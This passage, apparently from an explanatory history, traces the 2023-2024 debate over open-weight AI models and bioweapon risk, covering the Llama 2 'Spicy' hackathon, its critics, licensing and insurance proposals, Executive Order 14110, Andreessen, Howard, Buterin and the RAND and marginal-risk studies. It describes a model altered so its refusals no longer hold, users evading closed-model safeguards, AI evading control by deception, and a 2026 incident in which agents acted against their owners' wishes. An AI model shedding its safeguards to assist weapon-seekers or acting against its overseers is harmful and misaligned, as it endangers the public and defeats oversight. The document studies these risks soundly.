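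The authors called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that they kept no detailed records and based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risks. They could use search engines on their own devices during the exercise, but no group tried the task with search engines alone. Several of the chatbots were closed models, so the exercise was evidence about weak safeguards in general more than about open weights.

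In the second study, published that October, Gopal and colleagues dealt with open weights directly. They recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, for a hackathon (a short, intensive group session on one problem). The participants had to find out how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They questioned both Meta's original 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and the altered version, which the researchers called "Spicy". The team chose this virus because most people today have some immunity to it. The specialists they consulted put the chance that it would fail to spread at about 95 percent.

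Participants had to state openly that they wanted the virus as a weapon, which no real terrorist would do. The researchers reasoned that people could easily fool the safeguards of 2023, but that those safeguards usually stopped a self-declared bioterrorist. Allowing only such requests let them imitate a future model with nearly perfect refusals and test how well the refusals held up after somebody altered the weights.

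Eleven of the 17 followed this rule closely. Meta's version almost always refused them, while the altered version nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics. The researchers then checked the chat logs against a private list of the information required for each possible route to the virus. Nobody had collected everything for any route in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. False answers, including references to papers that didn't exist, wasted a good deal of the participants' time. Where participants had got stuck, the researchers questioned the altered model and found that it could supply the missing information if they asked the right question. They estimated that a user who could recognize and ignore the errors could get through the easiest route in half an hour, but a novice can't recognize them.

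The table sets out the comparisons that would bear on the danger and shows which of them the two studies made.

| Comparison | What it would measure | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with and without its refusals | Whether safeguards survive once people can alter the weights | Gopal and colleagues |
| Internet alone against internet plus a chatbot | Uplift in planning | Neither study |
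| Laboratory work with and without a chatbot | Uplift in actually making something | Neither study |

### The missing comparison

Critics mainly attacked the second row. In November, a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn (2023), published *Propaganda or Science* on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. 1a3orn had followed up every citation about biological weapons in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that argued some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

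1a3orn argued that good evidence would have to show both that the model supplies information people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to building a weapon. If knowledge accounts for only 0.1 percent of the difficulty, a model that supplies all of it removes only that 0.1 percent. 1a3orn cited a paper by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who held that turning knowledge into a working weapon was by far the harder part.

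The citations did badly on this test. Some led to statements by Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models for biological dangers. 1a3orn counted these as "more than zero evidence", but Anthropic had published its conclusions without the data. Another led to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an overview arguing that language models could open existing knowledge to more people. It contained no experiment, and 1a3orn noted that it called the risks still largely speculative. The only remaining evidence was the classroom exercise, which other policy papers also cited. After a few searches, 1a3orn thought most of the alarming material the students had found was easy to find online.

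1a3orn thought the hackathon had the same fault, and illustrated it by imagining a world where nobody invented good web search until 2020. Researchers there could give volunteers the first search engine, watch them find worrying papers about viruses, and report that search engines spread the means of mass death. Few people would accept that as a reason to ban search engines.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on AI risk, had funded the hackathon. By 1a3orn's count, it had also given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the classroom paper's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suspected that the foundation might have been paying for citations to support a conclusion it already held. Commenters replied that it had also funded research finding that AI contributes little to biological risk, and had supported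 the institute whose paper 1a3orn had cited against the knowledge argument. An employee of another organization it funded could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. Shared funding is a good reason to want independent replication, but the missing comparison would be just as serious whoever had funded the study.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the hackathon paper's first version, one co-author wrote that the team had not set out to show that Llama 2 was more useful to a terrorist than a search engine, and was quite uncertain whether it was. Another later agreed that including a group using only Google would have made the study considerably more rigorous. Both said their real concern was future models. A critic in the discussion asked what purpose a small, uncontrolled experiment served if the argument was about models that did not yet exist.

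Gopal and colleagues had a better answer on the value of a chatbot as a tutor. They pointed out that people constantly ask chatbots for things they could have looked up, because a chatbot simplifies the material and gathers it in one place. More people will also attempt an idea if it looks feasible. Participants in the forum discussion applied this argument to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and laboratories and intended to kill thousands, but it killed 13 people, partly because its gas was impure. One side concluded that motivated groups fail for lack of competent guidance, which a good model might provide. The critic concluded that written instructions cannot replace tacit knowledge. The history fits both conclusions, and only experiments in which people do laboratory work could distinguish between them.

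In the comments on 1a3orn's essay, a SecureBio employee said that researchers in this field often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, so the public record understates their case. 1a3orn answered that an organization asking for laws based on secret information must be above reproach in the reasoning it does show. That seems right, and it applied to Anthropic's unpublished tests as much as to the MIT work.

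The critics were therefore largely correct about Llama 2 itself. They had not shown that later models would be harmless, and no experiment on a 2023 model could have settled that question. According to a commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, the research institute RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already preparing the missing comparison. Controlled trials appeared in 2024.

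### From open letters to the Senate

The year's first prominent demand for limits had little to do with biology. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, but did not mention weapons. It also called for ways to track leaked models, less than three weeks after LLaMA appeared on 4chan.

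In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. The statement named no cause of extinction and no remedy, so people who disagreed about open models could all sign it.

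Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the biological argument to Blumenthal and Hawley's Senate subcommittee on July 25. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study with biosecurity specialists. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on expertise that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of 2023 could fill in a few of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He said that extending the trend by two to three years suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

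He wanted tighter security for chips and model weights, money for the science of measurement, and safety tests that a new model would have to pass before release. He accepted that the tests might slow AI development substantially. He also warned that even if careful companies succeeded, bad actors could still steal a model, build their own or repurpose a sufficiently powerful open-source one. He rejected Joy's remedy of "relinquishing" the technology, using Joy's own word, because he thought adversaries would then have it.

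The forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. No mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known, and critics can fairly say that events have not justified the urgency of 2023. But Amodei had predicted what AI would be able to do if nobody put guardrails in place, and several companies did add safeguards to the models they released in 2025. That condition was not met for those closed models, so the lack of an attack is weak evidence about whether he was right. Open-weight models are a better test because users can remove the guardrails. Whether those models could fill in "all the missing pieces" depends on whether the pieces include hands-on skill or only knowledge. The forecast was much bolder if they include hands-on skill, and the laboratory studies of 2025 and 2026 bear on that difference. In 2026 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*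 still held that the size of the danger depended on whom the tools would help most.

### Licenses or insurance

At the July hearing Blumenthal called for a new agency to regulate AI, The Washington Times (2023) reported. That month Anderljung and 23 colleagues described what such an agency might do. They came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons frontier models needed their own rules: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and abilities spread quickly.

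They wanted safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement. One option was to require companies to get a license before deploying a frontier model, and possibly before developing one. They doubted that voluntary promises would be enough, but they also warned against overregulation and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to write into law. Like the MIT researchers, they were concerned with the next generation of models and did not think existing ones had reached the danger point. Opponents such as the investor Marc Andreessen saw such rules as a way for big companies to shut out competitors.

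Anderljung and colleagues called open release "an important public good", but thought it might be prudent to hold back potentially dangerous abilities until developers could show that deployment was safe. They compared this to the embargo that security researchers observe on newly found software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe had already warned against applying that rule to AI. Nobody can say what would count as a patch for a downloadable model with knowledge of virology, and without one a temporary delay could become a permanent ban.

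Gopal and colleagues preferred mandatory insurance, backed by a liability rule like the one for nuclear power plants, whose owners are liable for the damage their plants cause, whoever is at fault. A developer that released weights, or failed to keep them secure, would have to pay for any resulting catastrophe above a set size and carry insurance against it. Premiums would rise with a model's biological abilities, so a harmless model would cost little to release and no official would need to decide which models to allow. The scheme depends on insurers being able to price an event that has never happened, using tests that hardly existed in 2023. 1a3orn expected such a rule to amount to a ban, and thought a similar one in 1995 would have prevented almost all open-source software.

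### The executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, required reports instead of adopting either scheme. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of weights, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or "could be easily modified" to do so. Its three examples are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". All three closely match items on Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities, the last almost word for word.

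A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. After Llama 2, any other rule for open weights would have been hard to justify.

Because there was no agreed test for such abilities, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they were protected, and share the results of safety tests, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop.

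The main threshold was far above the models that had started the argument. Llama 2's largest version took 1,720,320 chip-hours to train, and each chip could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.1 × 10^14 ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

That is about one fiftieth of the threshold, and the true figure is lower because chips never run at full speed. So Meta could have released the hackathon's model without reporting anything under this rule. A high threshold made sense for a first look at future models because it spared small developers. But it was bound to become a less accurate measure of danger, since better data and algorithms can produce leading models without record amounts of computing, as Anderljung and colleagues had already warned.

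Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of models whose weights are widely available. Biden also directed agencies that fund life-science research to require the scientists they funded to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. Soice and colleagues had also recommended screening, which is useful whether or not chatbots help terrorists, because an attacker who learned everything from library books would still need the DNA.

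President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He signed another in 2026 that includes some similar tasks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 order expands voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models but does not establish formal licensing or require companies to get clearance first.

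## How investors and open-source developers replied, 2023

In 2023, technology investors, open-source developers and academics replied sharply to the licensing proposals and warnings of extinction. The investors argued that AI would do immense good and that the fear of it was irrational. The developers and academics worried more that restriction would put too much power in too few hands. The two groups often appeared as allies, but their arguments differ, and they conflict on the concentration of power.

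### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen helped create the first widely used web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On June 6, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website. He promised a patient AI tutor for every child, faster science and an economic boom, and called the spread of AI a moral obligation.

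Andreessen then took up five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four but accepted the fifth, writing that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, "no question". On misuse, he therefore disagreed with advocates of restriction mostly about the remedy. Several of his best-known arguments don't concern misuse.

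| Andreessen's argument | Addresses misuse? | Addresses loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no goals of its own | No | Yes |
| The fear is a moral panic and cannot be tested | Partly | Yes, this is its main target |
| Sincere reformers end up serving companies that profit from rules | No, it concerns motives | No, it concerns motives |
| AI is only math and code, so a ban would require tyranny | Yes | Yes |
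| Harmful uses are already crimes, and AI can help prevent them | Yes | No |
| The greater risk is that China wins | No | No |

Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that animals evolved to fight for survival, whereas people build, own and control AI, which is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This argument does not rule out misuse, because a terrorist would supply the goal, and the user's intentions matter even more if AI does only what its user wants.

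Andreessen's answer is also weak on loss of control, as another investor pointed out the following week. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from Point Nine, a venture capital firm investing in AI startups, agreed completely with him about the benefits but accused him of psychoanalyzing worried people instead of answering them. Its example was an AI given the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. It isn't alive and bears no grudge, but it pursues the goal it was given in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI's agents behaved a little like this in the 2026 incident. That incident doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, but it does show that software can act against its owners' wishes without being alive.

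Andreessen supported his charge of moral panic by noting that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet had all frightened people. He cited the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and where the archive listed those people. A collection of false alarms can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false. Andreessen granted that a panic may start from a legitimate concern.

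Andreessen's request for evidence was better founded, and he was right that the evidence was thin. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was approaching a danger zone. Those questions were hard to answer in 2023 for a takeover by superhuman machines. For biological misuse, a comparison with groups that had only the internet would have been a fairly good test, but 1a3orn found that November that this comparison was missing.

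### Crimes, defenses and China

Andreessen thought banning AI to prevent misuse was impossible. He argued that plutonium is hard to get, but anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open code. To stop people from doing so, a world government would have to monitor every computer, and then "we would not have a society left to protect".

Few people in the debate wanted to ban all AI. Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for frontier models, which only a small number of organizations could afford to train. A government can inspect those organizations without monitoring every laptop. Andreessen's objection becomes stronger once a dangerous ability is cheap to reproduce. Toner's argument about smaller and smaller computers is a more careful version of that objection.

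One of Andreessen's two remedies was to enforce existing law. He pointed out that hacking the Pentagon, making a bioweapon and committing terrorism are already crimes, and said he knew of no proposed harmful use of AI that was legal. But the threat of prison does little to stop the people Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual, who would go ahead whatever happened to them, and a conviction can't undo a pandemic. For this reason, American law also restricts who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. Outlawing bioterrorism therefore doesn't settle whether the law should also limit access to tools that make it easier.

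The other remedy was to use AI for defense, including cyberdefense, biological defense and hunting terrorists. Andreessen reasoned that the same capabilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it a powerful tool for people with good aims. His one worked example was fake video, where he proposed cryptographic signatures so people could prove a recording is genuine. That could work for video, but Shevlane and Dafoe had already explained why the balance between attack and defense differs from one field to another. In 2026, when open models could hack well, it became easier to check whether they help defenders in computer security.

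Jacobs asked who would build these defenses, since Andreessen seemed to want government kept out. Andreessen's closing plan does give governments a role, working "vigorously" with private companies, but he doesn't say who should pay or what to do if a dangerous model arrives before the defense against it.

Andreessen ended with what he called the scariest risk, that China would achieve global dominance in AI and spread its use for controlling populations. He wanted the United States and its allies to develop AI as fast as they could, and he borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." This argument about state power could justify speed even if the danger from terrorists were real, but it doesn't help estimate how large that danger is.

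It is also hard to reconcile with another part of his plan, which would allow no regulatory barriers to open source "whatsoever", because Chinese companies and soldiers can download open American weights as easily as anyone else. Andreessen could reply that the United States gains more from having the world build on its models. That argument became important in Washington in 2024 and 2025, but he doesn't make it in the 2023 essay.

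### The precautionary principle

Licensing and pre-release testing both require a developer to show that a model is acceptably safe before others can use it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen attacked the precautionary principle, the thinking behind such rules. The principle is, roughly, that society should guard against serious harm even before science has established that the harm is likely. The manifesto calls it "deeply immoral" and an enemy that "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire".

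Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" uses nuclear power as its main example against the precautionary principle. He believes activists invented the principle to stop civilian reactors, and that this was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Similarly, he thinks any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, because AI could save people from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he calls those preventable deaths "a form of murder".

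The precautionary principle can mean weakly that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger, or strongly that an activity should be forbidden until somebody proves it safe. The strong version would have stopped many useful inventions. Anderljung and colleagues came close to it when they suggested withholding dangerous abilities from open release until developers could demonstrate safe deployment, though they meant this for a small class of models. The economist John Quiggin (2023) objected to the manifesto's rejection of the principle and thought solar power was a much better case for optimism about technology than nuclear power. The world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as all the nuclear capacity in operation.

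The claim that delay kills is a serious one, since the cost of a medicine that arrives late is real even though nobody can name the victims. But it is only half of a comparison. On average, a delay saves lives if:

fall in the probability of catastrophe × deaths in the catastrophe > deaths caused by the delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay would cause 1 million deaths and a catastrophe would kill 1 billion people. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. The manifesto counts only the deaths from delay. In 2023 nobody had a good estimate of how much a delay would lower the probability of catastrophe, so this calculation can't settle who was right. It does show that both sides needed to count both kinds of death.

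The harm from delay also depends on what is delayed. Keeping a model's weights private causes fewer deaths than preventing the model from being built, because doctors and drug researchers can still use it through its developer's service. An argument against slowing all AI is therefore weaker when applied to restrictions on open release.

### Howard and the concentration of power

In May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, developed the point in July in a review of Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposal. They had given him a copy before publication, and one of them, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism of it.

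Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing could be disastrous if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten society. If AI never becomes that powerful, he thought licensing would be unnecessary and do limited harm.

He reasons that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that its users will never do harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself away from the public and let people use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the model, study its internals and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else grows with each generation of models.

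Howard argued that if full access to AI models were restricted, anyone who wanted power would try to get it. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million, which most governments and hundreds of companies could afford. Others could steal the weights, bribe an employee or take a job at the agency that grants the licenses. The public would have only the restricted service and could not defend itself against people with full access. Howard called this future the "Dislightenment" because he thought it would reverse the Enlightenment's move toward trusting ordinary people with education and the vote.

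Andreessen had argued almost the opposite about concentration. He thought the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody, as Tesla did when it moved from sports cars to cheaper models, and he saw free chatbots as evidence that the same thing was happening with AI. Howard thought free chatbots would not be enough, because a few people could still decide what a chatbot may tell its billion users and keep the unrestricted version for themselves.

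Howard's claim that restriction can't contain models is in some tension with his claim that it keeps them in too few hands. Both can be true if copies reach rich organizations and criminals but not ordinary citizens. Yet his list of those who would have full access includes people who download stolen weights from hidden websites, and everyone who copies the file from them. Easier leaks reduce the power anyone gains by keeping the weights secret.

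Later events partly support Howard. LLaMA had already leaked within about a week of its release, and downloadable models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. But these models spread mainly because companies, many of them Chinese, chose to publish them, whereas Howard had expected theft. He had also suggested that video gamers might pool their computers to train open models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of closed weights, although a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

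Publishing weights also leaves the power that comes from computing hardware with those who own it. A student and a company with 100,000 chips can hold the same file, but the company can run far more copies of the model and train its successor. Open weights do let the student inspect and alter the model without permission, which is a real but limited check on its developer.

Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. He argued that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it, so training one can't be harmful. The law could hold users responsible, and it could require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks for the riskiest connections. In a later statement that Willison quoted, Howard added that if developers were liable for what others do with general-purpose tools, only big businesses with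 large legal teams could build them.

This approach works well for a hospital or a bank, which regulators can find and penalize, but a terrorist would not comply with disclosure rules. Howard's better answer is to protect the things an attacker would need. If a tabletop machine for printing DNA could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, he wrote, securing all such machines would be a big job, but much smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers.

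Howard thought there was time to proceed slowly. He cited an estimate by two forecasters, one of them at OpenAI, that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. Progress since then makes that estimate look much too low. That weakens his case for waiting but makes his fear about concentrated power more urgent, because that fear was about what happens if AI becomes extremely capable.

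Howard argued that "if everyone got access to the full power of AI", most people would use it to create and protect. Musk had said much the same in 2015, and both arguments are weak where no defense exists.

### Mozilla's statement

That October, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It made a milder version of the open-source case and gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signers included Yann LeCun of Meta, Andrew Ng of the startup investor AI Fund, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The field's leaders were divided. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the statement on extinction in May.

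The statement that LeCun and Ng endorsed accepts that malicious people can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but says that both are also true of proprietary technology. It calls the belief that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition.

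Few serious opponents held that belief so absolutely. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, had called open release an important public good. The signers also admitted that they differed on how developers should manage and release open models, so someone could sign the statement and still support withholding a particular model.

The claim about scrutiny is strongest for faults that independent researchers can find and developers can fix in the next version, such as a model being biased or easy to trick. Howard cited a related worry from Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor that if a handful of companies supply all the models, a single weakness may affect everyone who relies on them. But scrutiny helps less when the problem is a dangerous ability that works as intended. Outsiders may find it sooner in an open model, but by then anyone who wants the ability could already have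 a copy of the model.

### Baptists, bootleggers and motives

Andreessen explained the demand for AI regulation with an old idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States prohibited alcohol, many devout Baptists supported the ban because they believed drinking was destroying society. Bootleggers made fortunes because the ban removed their legal competitors. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe in existential risk from AI. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open source.

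Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, promising to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he observed that the same banks had since become much larger, though this doesn't show that the law made them grow. He also suggested that anyone with a salary or grant for studying AI risk was probably a bootlegger, and that the movement had become a cult. Jacobs followed one of the essay's links about people paid to attack AI and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits along with some concerns.

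The suspicion about companies was reasonable. In Fortune, Guzman (2023) noted that Sam Altman had recommended a licensing system while speaking against regulatory capture, meaning control of regulators by the industry they regulate. A company that already has lawyers, money and a leading model can bear the cost of a license more easily than a newcomer.

Opponents of restriction had business interests too. Guzman noted that AI was central to many of the startups Andreessen backed. A partner at Andreessen's firm signed Mozilla's statement, as did employees of Meta, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral, all of which had a business interest in open models. A company can also use openness against its competitors. In October 2022, Altman proposed in an email to OpenAI's board that it release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. According to the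 email, which a lawsuit made public and Willison (2026) quoted, this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to find funding.

The manifesto partly defends investors by citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. If so, Andreessen can get rich and still do far more good for others than for himself. But an average across many inventions can't show that a particular release is safe.

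A motive can make a statement uninformative without making it false. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and then hears its developer warn about it. If the developer would give that warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, the probability rises to 25 percent:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

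If the developer profits from alarm and would give the warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real, the probability stays at 10 percent rather than falling to zero. Reassurance from an investor who would offer it regardless also leaves the probability unchanged. In both cases it is sensible to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker, such as a published experiment. Andreessen agreed in principle, writing that it isn't enough to attack people's motives and that their arguments should be considered on the merits.

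A financial stake in AI doesn't reliably predict opinion either. Point Nine also stood to profit from AI startups, but it thought Andreessen was wrong about the risk.

A company's motives matter more when it proposes the wording of a rule, since it has reason to prefer wording that hurts its rivals. Even then, the rule itself is the best evidence of whether it would do so. A licensing board that can turn away newcomers strongly protects established companies. Biden's executive order protected them much less, because it required reports only from developers training with enormous amounts of computing power.

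### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen's manifesto on November 27 with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He had sought comments from both camps, including from Nate Soares, who led an institute concerned with loss of control, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

Buterin agreed with Andreessen that most technology has made people better off and that delay can do terrible harm, but he also agreed with the people Andreessen attacked that advanced AI might be an exception. He called his alternative "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralized, democratic and differential. As he summarized it in *d/acc* (2025), society should speed up technology in general but favor the kinds that help it defend itself over those that help it cause harm.

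This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development. But Buterin was much warier of central authority, and Bostrom's more drastic remedies would need a great deal of it. Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, quoted his complaint that both sides had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His view of the danger of concentrated power was close to Howard's, though he took the threat from superintelligent AI more seriously.

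Buterin also disagreed with Andreessen about markets. The scientist Michael Nielsen observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin doubted the pursuit of profit would pick out the right technologies by itself. For example, a company can charge for a chatbot every month, but few customers will pay much for protection against a pandemic that hasn't started, so governments or donors have to fund much of biological defense.

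Buterin's approach is more useful for deciding where to spend money than for deciding whether to publish a particular model. A general-purpose model may help one person design a vaccine and another weaken one, so it is neither a defensive technology nor an offensive one. Spending on cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production, for example, would protect people from both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

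## Measuring the risk that open release adds, 2024

Critics in 2023 complained that nobody had compared chatbots with what people could already find elsewhere. In February 2024, 25 researchers responded with a method for doing so. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explained how to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. Many of the researchers worked at universities, and others worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla's AI company, all of which had reasons to want open models.

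### Six steps

The method comes from threat modeling, in which computer-security specialists ask who might attack a system, how they would do it, and what already stands in their way. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, as it would be without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk.
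5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps provide the baseline for the fourth. An open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is on Wikipedia, or if it writes phishing emails that spam filters would catch anyway. Analysts can also compare an open model with a closed one, but Kapoor and colleagues wanted them to check how well the closed model's safeguards work, since users can often get around them.

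"Marginal" here means additional, as in economics, not small. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and got opposite answers. In one, they judged that open image models had added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. People can fine-tune these models to depict a particular person, anyone can then use the result on an ordinary laptop, and there were already documented victims.

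"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the added risk to be low for software that searches for security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for this for years, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found the same recently discovered flaw, so on that example the open model gave an attacker nothing new. The judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

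### The steps applied to biology

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps. One was the 2023 hackathon in which Gopal and colleagues tested an altered Llama 2. The table shows how each step applies to the hackathon, along with the score.

| Step | What it involves in this case | Score for the hackathon study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone without laboratory training seeks a known pandemic virus with an altered model's help | Clear |
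| Existing risk | How likely that person is to succeed using only the internet and textbooks | Missing |
| Existing defenses | Immunity in the population, scarcity of skills, controls on materials and DNA machines | Partial, since the study left out the controls |
| Marginal risk | Whether the altered model helps more than a search engine, or more than a closed model whose refusals someone has evaded | Missing |
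| Ease of defense | Whether new measures could offset the added risk | Missing, since the study proposed liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty | How the answer would change with better models | Missing |

Other sources can partly fill some of these gaps. On existing risk, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, cited a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, and those killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in all. This suggests that such attacks are rare and usually fail. But the record is little help in estimating the risk from a pandemic virus, because one successful attack could kill more people than every attack in the database.

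According to the same report, defense could cost far more than attack. A university laboratory might recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while developing a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. Measures that stop an attacker early, such as screening DNA orders, therefore look like better value than measures that begin after an outbreak.

Of the seven studies, only the one on child sexual abuse material was complete by this standard. The studies of phishing, malware, disinformation and biology offered no evidence of marginal risk, and one on voice cloning offered some. Kapoor and colleagues said these gaps did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger. The scoring is a little harsh for the hackathon, because its main aim was to test refusals.

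The framework has limits, most of which its creators acknowledged. It does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits, so it can't determine whether a developer should publish a model. It also does not cover dangers nobody has thought of, and its creators deliberately left out AI takeover.

### RAND's planning exercise

In biology, the most important gap was the fourth step. Two controlled studies published in January 2024 tried to fill part of it by comparing people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet.

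Mouton and colleagues recruited teams of three to play attackers planning a large-scale biological attack. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, identified only as A and B. The main comparison was therefore between four teams without a chatbot and eight with one. Each team had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

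Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements over two days before giving final scores. The researchers combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalizes lopsided plans, since an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

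The teams without a chatbot averaged 3.52, and those with one averaged 3.30. No plan was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack. Chatbot A refused so many questions that its users mostly went back to Google. Chatbot B answered more readily, but having to check its answers slowed its users down.

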